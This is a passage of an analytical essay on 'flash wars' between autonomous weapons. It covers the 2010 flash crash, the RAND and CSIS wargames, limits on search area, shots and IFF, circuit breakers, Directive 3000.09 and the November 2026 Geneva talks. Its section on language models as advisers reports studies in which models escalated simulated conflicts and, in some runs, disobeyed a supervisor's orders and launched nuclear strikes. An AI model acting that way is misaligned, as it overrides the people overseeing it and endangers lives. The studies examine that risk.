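Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much the same as prices fell as they had on the three days before. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Programs that cause no trouble on ordinary days can therefore do harm together on a bad one, and testing each program alone would not reveal this.

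The official account also left out fake sell orders that US prosecutors later said had contributed to the crash. They charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over the orders, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. A third party might likewise send false signals to two opposing forces, and ECFR warns that attacks are harder to trace when there is no pilot.

Markets had two protections that hostile armies lack. The exchange had the authority to pause everyone's trading, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists in international politics. Exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, while armies cannot undo a missile strike.

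### RAND's wargame

The research institute RAND simulated a confrontation of this kind in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players directed forces that included AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and they could choose how much autonomy each system had. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

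Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. By switching to automatic, a side can show its opponent that it will answer an attack even if its leaders hesitate. But the opponent may not notice a change of software setting, and the side that makes it has less chance to stop its weapons from responding to a false alarm. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, if a warship turns away to show restraint, software that uses only speed and distance may not recognize the turn as restraint.

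Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attack that kills people is more likely to bring retaliation. However, RAND found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones does not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation that has discussed the game, distinguishes humans deterring machines, machines deterring humans, and machines deterring each other. A flash war in the strict sense could happen only in the third case.

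RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. If escalation occurs in the only game played, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. One game also cannot show that speed caused the escalation. If half of all games escalated with slow systems and three-quarters with fast ones, researchers would need to play about 58 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

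CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that CSIS ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the games varied what they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's machines, but it did not test how the machines respond to each other.

### Language models as advisers

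Software may also escalate a conflict more slowly, through the advice it gives commanders. Researchers have studied this in experiments with language models, the text-writing programs behind products such as ChatGPT. The experiments test advice and command decisions, not weapons.

The best-known early simulation, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because it used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025) in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions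 were still more common than escalating ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

Elbaum and Panter replayed the version of the game that starts without a conflict, using Mistral 7B, a small model they expected to be hard to restrain. Actions scored from −2 points for steps such as starting peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37. It fell by 48% when they lowered a setting called temperature, and by 57% when they instead told the model to consider de-escalation before acting. That instruction also cut nuclear actions from about six across ten games to none.

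Temperature controls how often a model chooses an answer other than the one it scores highest. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose negotiation has a raw score of 3 and attack a raw score of 1. The model attacks 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, less than 2% at 0.5, and practically never at 0.01. Lowering the temperature makes attacks rarer only because negotiation has the higher score. If attack had the higher score, the model would attack practically every time at 0.01.

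Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a few words of instruction can matter a great deal, but they come from one model and ten games per setting. The games also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every threat would have scored well.

Other work from 2025 is less reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that stronger reasoning did not remove the danger. In some simulations, models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter report that when Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios, some recommended escalation far more often than others. An army that changed its software supplier might therefore give its commanders different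 advice, even if its doctrine stayed the same. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they identify a problem to test for but do not measure how large it is now.

### What might stop an exchange

The reply model assumes that both sides have unlimited weapons. Suppose instead that each side has 100 missiles, the first act is one missile, k is 1.1 and there is one reply a second. One side runs out after 31 seconds, when the two have fired nearly 200 missiles. Limited stocks rule out the enormous numbers in the table, but the exchange here is still over before anyone steps in at the one-minute mark. Those 200 missiles could easily start a war, and a side that is about to run out also has a reason to use other weapons.

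Distance gives better protection. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cross 100 km. If each side replies only after a missile hits, people have time to intervene before the first reply. Two swarms 600 metres apart, using the same missiles, could exchange 30 replies in a minute, and at k = 1.1 the last would be 17 times as large as the first act. Flash wars are therefore most plausible where hostile forces operate close together, such as in a narrow strait or along a disputed border. ECFR notes that cyberspace has no physical distance to slow an attack.

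Even after a local exchange, leaders would normally have to authorise a larger war. This is probably the strongest objection, and the Cold War supports it. Altmann and Sauer recount that warning systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks several times, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because of a training tape. A ballistic missile would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours, so people had time to check, found no attack and did not retaliate.

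After an automated exchange, however, a check would find a real attack. Leaders would have to decide what to do next with their own people dead and little evidence that sun glint had started the exchange. They might also be relying on software for advice, and James Johnson, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued in 2020 that decision aids which replace human empathy and intuition would be "fundamentally destabilizing". Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could threaten nuclear submarines or command systems, so even a conventional exchange might make a government fear for its nuclear forces. Leaders could still refuse to go further, but they would be under much more pressure than the officers who checked the Cold War alarms.

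Nobody has recorded a flash war. One reason is that most autonomous weapons in service are defences such as Phalanx, which shoots at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it. Such a weapon may destroy an aircraft by mistake, but it does not counterattack. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism needs autonomous weapons on both sides. It is still rare for two hostile forces to have autonomous weapons that can attack each other at close range, so there have been few situations in which a flash war could have happened.

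Luck could also explain a clean record. Suppose each shot provokes a random number of further shots, averaging 1.1 and following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Such exchanges grow on average, but about 82% of them die out because at some point nobody replies. If ten separate errors each set off an exchange, the chance that all ten would die out is about 14%. A navy whose ten past errors were all harmless could therefore still have a dangerous response rule.

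## Limits on fast weapons, in design and between states

An armed force can set the rule that determines whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out, as well as the area a weapon searches, the objects it may attack and the number of shots it may fire. It can tighten these settings without waiting for better software or a treaty. Some limits slow the weapon almost not at all, but others remove much of the advantage that made it worth buying, and a government may refuse those unless its rival accepts them too.

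### Area, time and type of target

A drone that hunts tanks can attack the wrong vehicle only if it meets one, so a smaller search area means fewer mistakes. In the brigade example, scouts saw a tank formation 20 minutes before the drones arrived. At 20 km/h, the tanks could by then be anywhere within 6.7 km of that spot, a circle of about 140 square kilometres. If the drones arrived after 5 minutes, the circle would cover only 9 square kilometres. Suppose there is one friendly or civilian vehicle in every 10 square kilometres, and the recogniser mistakes one in 20 of these for a tank. The drones would then wrongly attack an average of 0.7 vehicles in the large circle and 0.04 in the small one.

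Limiting the area of an attack does not slow it, but if the drones arrive late, a commander who confines them to the small circle will miss most of the tanks that have moved on. Getting the drones there sooner can make the attack safer, because the commander can then keep to the small circle without missing most of the tanks.

Limiting how long a drone can fly reduces the risk that the situation changes during its flight. If friendly troops enter the area once every 10 hours on average, a drone that circles for an hour has about a 10% chance of meeting them, and one that circles for 15 minutes has a 2.5% chance. But the army needs four short flights to watch the area for an hour, and together they are as risky as the long one unless someone spends a few minutes before each launch checking where the troops are.

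Limits on target type work best when the permitted target moves or looks different from everything else. A battery that fires automatically only at objects faster than 1,000 metres per second will not fire automatically at a correctly tracked fighter, because no fighter flies that fast. The rule does not delay shots at fast missiles, though a person must approve shots at slower ones. It might not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because if interference created the track, as Hawley believes, the false track could have had any speed.

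### Shot limits and automatic fire under saturation

A limit on shots caps the losses from a mistake, though it does not prevent the mistake. Suppose the fast side in the earlier duel must stop after a set number of shots until a person renews its permission, which takes 3 seconds. It still fires at the slower enemy every 2 seconds and hits half the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if it attacks a friendly formation by mistake. The person notices the mistake when asked to renew permission or, if there is no limit, after 20 seconds.

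| Shots before renewal | Chance of winning | Friendly aircraft lost per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 64% | 1 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.5 |
| No limit | 76% | 5 |

A limit of two shots lowers the chance of winning a fight by 12 percentage points. If a defeat means losing 10 aircraft, the limit adds an average loss of 1.2 aircraft per fight. It saves four aircraft each time the weapon attacks a friendly formation, so it reduces total losses only if such attacks happen in more than about three fights out of ten. On a day without an enemy, the limit adds no losses because there is no duel to lose.

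The same reasoning favours reserving automatic fire for saturation attacks, in which more targets arrive than people can approve. If an operator needs 10 seconds per target and the attackers are a minute away, the operator can approve up to six targets, and the battery can switch to automatic at the seventh. The Patriot example assumed 4.1 false alarms in 30 days. If the batteries had used automatic mode on only three of those days, an average of about 0.4 false alarms would have occurred in that mode, and people would have judged the rest.

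This limit is most dangerous in the first seconds of a surprise attack, when the battery is still waiting for approvals. Interference that produces seven false tracks could also switch the battery to automatic, so a second radar should confirm the count. The crew must also keep track of which mode the battery is in. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown did not do this.

### Safe corridors and IFF

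Returning aircraft are at particular risk because, like missiles, they fly towards the ship or base the weapon defends. A safe corridor is a route on which the weapon may not fire without a person's approval. At 50 km from a ship, a corridor 10 km wide covers about 3% of the circle around it. The weapon can still fire without waiting for approval at missiles from the other 97%, but an enemy who located the corridor by watching the jets come home could send missiles through it. Commanders can make the corridor harder to find by moving it and opening it only when they expect aircraft. A corridor also depends on people knowing about it, and several people in USS Gettysburg's combat information centre did not know the jets' route or when they would return.

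Reliable IFF requires money and maintenance before the fight, but it does not slow a weapon in combat, since a query takes a fraction of a second. In the Patriot example, if IFF failed on one sortie in 1,000 instead of one in 100, false alarms would fall from 4.1 to 0.41.

A ship's crew can also check their identification set by querying aircraft they know are friendly. If a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working set one time in 100, three in a row would fail to answer one time in a million. Three silences almost certainly mean that the ship's set is broken or that someone is jamming it. Either way, the crew should stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy, and the software could turn off automatic fire until the set works again.

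### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker for a weapon stops it from firing after an anomaly, as the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in 2010. Possible triggers include a late IFF reply from the target, a lost data link, two radars that disagree, or more shots than the commander expected. After USS Gettysburg fired on the F/A-18s, the symbol for the supposed missile turned blue, meaning "friendly", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Software could have blocked further launches as soon as the symbol changed.

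Breakers will sometimes trip during real attacks. Suppose one trips in 10% of real fights, forcing the side into its slower mode and cutting its chance of winning those fights from 76% to 50%. Its average chance of winning across all real fights then falls by 2.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to losing about 0.26 aircraft per fight. If the side shoots down one of its own aircraft per fight in fast mode, the breaker is worth having as long as it prevents more than about a quarter of those losses.

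An enemy who learns what triggers the breaker may try to set it off, for example by imitating a friendly signal. The breaker should therefore hand the decision to a person instead of shutting the weapon down completely. The armed forces also need to control the breaker themselves. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires that no company be able to disable a national security AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which rules out a breaker that only the manufacturer can operate.

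A circuit breaker on one side's weapons can stop a flash war whatever the other side does. Suppose A's software fires one missile by mistake, each reply is 10% larger than the last strike, and A's software may reply only once before it must wait for a person. B answers the first shot, A answers B, B answers again, and then A's weapons hold fire. The four strikes together are less than five times the size of the first. But A has to absorb B's last strike without replying immediately. That may be tolerable for a fleet, but not for a drone swarm that a single strike could destroy.

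### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy already includes several of these limits. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and can be stopped. According to the Congressional Research Service, testers must show that a weapon functions in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its controls and displays must also be easy for trained operators to understand.

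Testing adds months before a weapon enters service but does not slow it in combat. It can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, whereas limits on area or target type contain only the errors that their designers had in mind. Finding an error helps only if the developers fully fix it, which did not happen with Patriot.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group gathers information for the two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding, but that senior officials decide. In another Breaking Defense article, he said that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon and does not cover early research. The directive is a procedure for approving weapons, and its strictness depends on the officials who apply it.

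Evidence is mixed on how carefully the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

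The principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the directive. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were decision aids, so the survey doesn't show that any autonomous weapon skipped its review. The lack of monitoring is still a concern, because a trial before fielding cannot show how a system will perform after the weather, the enemy or the software changes.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

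The memorandum of 5 June required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must account for rapid changes in AI and ensure that the forces adopt systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for controllability, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. An operator who has no time to veto an attack cannot take corrective action during it, though a commander could still change the settings before the next one.

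The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and no revised text seems to have appeared in public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones from a memo of 30 November, none of which mention a revised text. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can say what has changed, and the 2023 version remains the best guide.

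Gallego's letter asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk to American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgement. Some officers share his caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

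A Hegseth memo of 28 September on weapons that shoot down drones suggests how the Pentagon now weighs delay against testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim approval while others finish the paperwork. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed.

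The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which makes sense when drones are attacking a base every week. It leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. It is harder to decide which changes to a weapon are material enough to require another review. A software update that alters a few weights may look minor in the paperwork but change how the weapon classifies a friendly drone. If a service treats such updates as immaterial, the ban on repeated reviews could let through errors that another trial would catch.

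Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. Just Security notes, however, that the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

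### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

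Before the conference, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement but left its legal status open. Human Rights Watch, with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked governments in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to turn those elements into a binding protocol within a year. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

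The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, and that Ukraine supported or was open to a protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

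Two more years is a long time when the weapons' software can change in a week. But the experts are starting from an agreed list of elements, and a text that the largest military powers had not agreed to would do little to limit the competition between them.

### Whether existing law is enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricts all others. It argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The law requires commanders to weigh the harm to civilians, which they cannot do for a place nobody has identified yet. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people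 unless states prohibit these weapons.

American and Russian delegations have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern these weapons. A US working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks also argued that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths, in which case a broad ban would lead to more deaths. In missile defence, for example, a gun that stops a missile over a city protects the people below.

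Both sides agree that existing law applies. They disagree about how far its general duties can guide a commander deciding whether a drone may search 9 square kilometres or 140. No existing treaty gives a figure, and a new one probably could not either, because the right area depends on how many civilians are present. A treaty could still require states to set limits on area, time and target before each use.

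The United States would give up little by accepting that much, since its own directive already calls for such limits. But it could no longer change those limits at will, and it would be relying on Russia to keep the same rule. Relying on Russia is the more serious problem, because a government that limits its weapons while its rival secretly does not is in the position of the slow side in the earlier payoff example.

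### The difficulty of verification

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles or uranium enrichment, which inspectors can count or measure. Autonomy is mostly software, and the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval. The American Switchblade 600, for example, could pursue a chosen target after losing its link, but according to Just Security, operators still flew the early versions by hand until the final dive. Command software may also choose the targets, as CSIS points out, and inspectors would not find that software by examining the drone.

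Inspectors could fairly easily check enough drones. If 5% of a large fleet carried forbidden software, a random sample of 60 drones would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But an army could load approved software before the inspectors arrived and replace it after they left. It would also be reluctant to show its target-recognition software to foreigners, who could use what they learned to design decoys.

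In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of each attack and give an international body only its hash, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If someone questioned an attack, the army could open that one record and prove that it had not been altered since the hash was handed over.

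Such records could also show whether operators examined the targets before approving attacks. An operator who approved 40 attacks in 40 seconds did not. But an army that wanted to cheat could fly some drones without keeping records, and the body that holds the codes would not know that any records were missing. Records are therefore more useful for proving a government's good faith than for catching one that cheats.

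### Agreements about what rivals can see

Some agreements avoid the problem by covering behaviour that each side can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

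A minimum distance between armed drones would be a suitable rule for a new agreement. Missiles flying at 300 metres per second would take 200 seconds to cross the gap between two swarms 60 km apart, compared with 2 seconds at 600 metres. Each side could check the distance with its own radar, without seeing the other's code. The rule would help only if both sides kept to it, and it would be hard to apply in a narrow strait, where flash wars are most plausible. The 1972 agreement also relied on captains to use common sense in situations the text had not foreseen, whereas engineers would have to turn a new agreement into instructions that software can follow.

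In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. A phone call cannot stop an exchange that lasts a minute, but it may affect what leaders do next if the other side answers. In February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

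A government that attacks by accident will say so, but a deliberate attacker may also claim an accident. Suppose the attacked country's leaders think an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that a deliberate attacker would claim an accident half the time. The claim should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 67%. If the attacker also opens a sealed record that only one deliberate attacker in ten could fake, the estimate should rise to 95%. A communication channel between the two countries would therefore be much more useful if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence to exchange.

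Bans on certain targets are also easier to check than a ban on autonomy. The code that Ukrainian investigators recovered from Russian drones listed the kinds of object the software was trained to attack. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people, the category "person" in such a list would be strong evidence of a violation. But investigators would need to recover the weapon and read its code, which an army can encrypt. Under such a treaty, a drone could also still attack trucks and kill their drivers.

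Earlier bans suggest that such a rule can last without inspections when the weapon is not very useful. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have fielded such lasers on a large scale. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines covers a weapon that many armies value. Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia. Drones that need no radio link to attack soldiers look more like mines than lasers, because they are cheap and the war in Ukraine has created demand for them.

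### Which limits a country can adopt alone

A country should adopt a limit even if its rivals do not, provided the limit reduces friendly fire without giving up speed. In the payoff example, a side that faces a fast rival loses 6 aircraft per fight in fast mode, one of them to its own fire. If better IFF and safe corridors cut losses to its own fire from 1 to 0.1, the side loses 5.1 in total, whether or not its rival improves its IFF too. For most armed forces, realistic testing, narrow target criteria, and allowing automatic fire only under saturation are also worth adopting alone, as are circuit breakers that rarely trip in real fights. Area and time limits usually are too, at least where friendly troops or civilians are nearby.

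Shot limits are different because they slow the weapon down. Suppose fast mode attacks a friendly formation in one fight out of five and destroys five aircraft each time, which gives the same average of one per fight. Against an unlimited rival, a side loses about 6.6 aircraft per fight with a two-shot limit and 6 without one. If both sides accept the limit, each loses 5.2. But either could then cut its losses to about 4.6 by secretly dropping the limit, so the agreement needs a way to check compliance. A ban on fast mode and a minimum distance between forces have the same problem, though cheating on distance is much easier to see.

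Measures a country takes alone can also make agreement harder. Fewer friendly-fire losses make fast mode more attractive, and in the earlier model a modest improvement in safety led both sides to switch to it and lose more aircraft than before. Safer weapons will therefore not end the competition in speed by themselves, but IFF is still worth fixing because it also protects pilots in slow mode.

A ban on autonomous attacks on people falls between the two groups. An army whose infantry fights close to the enemy has its own reason to accept a ban, because software that can barely tell a soldier from a farmer is unlikely to tell one side's soldiers from the other's. An army that sends drones deep behind enemy lines puts its own troops at less risk and has more to gain from the attacks. Ukraine has tested such drones but was still among the states open to a protocol in Geneva. This is consistent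 if Ukraine would accept the limit only together with Russia, which opposed it.
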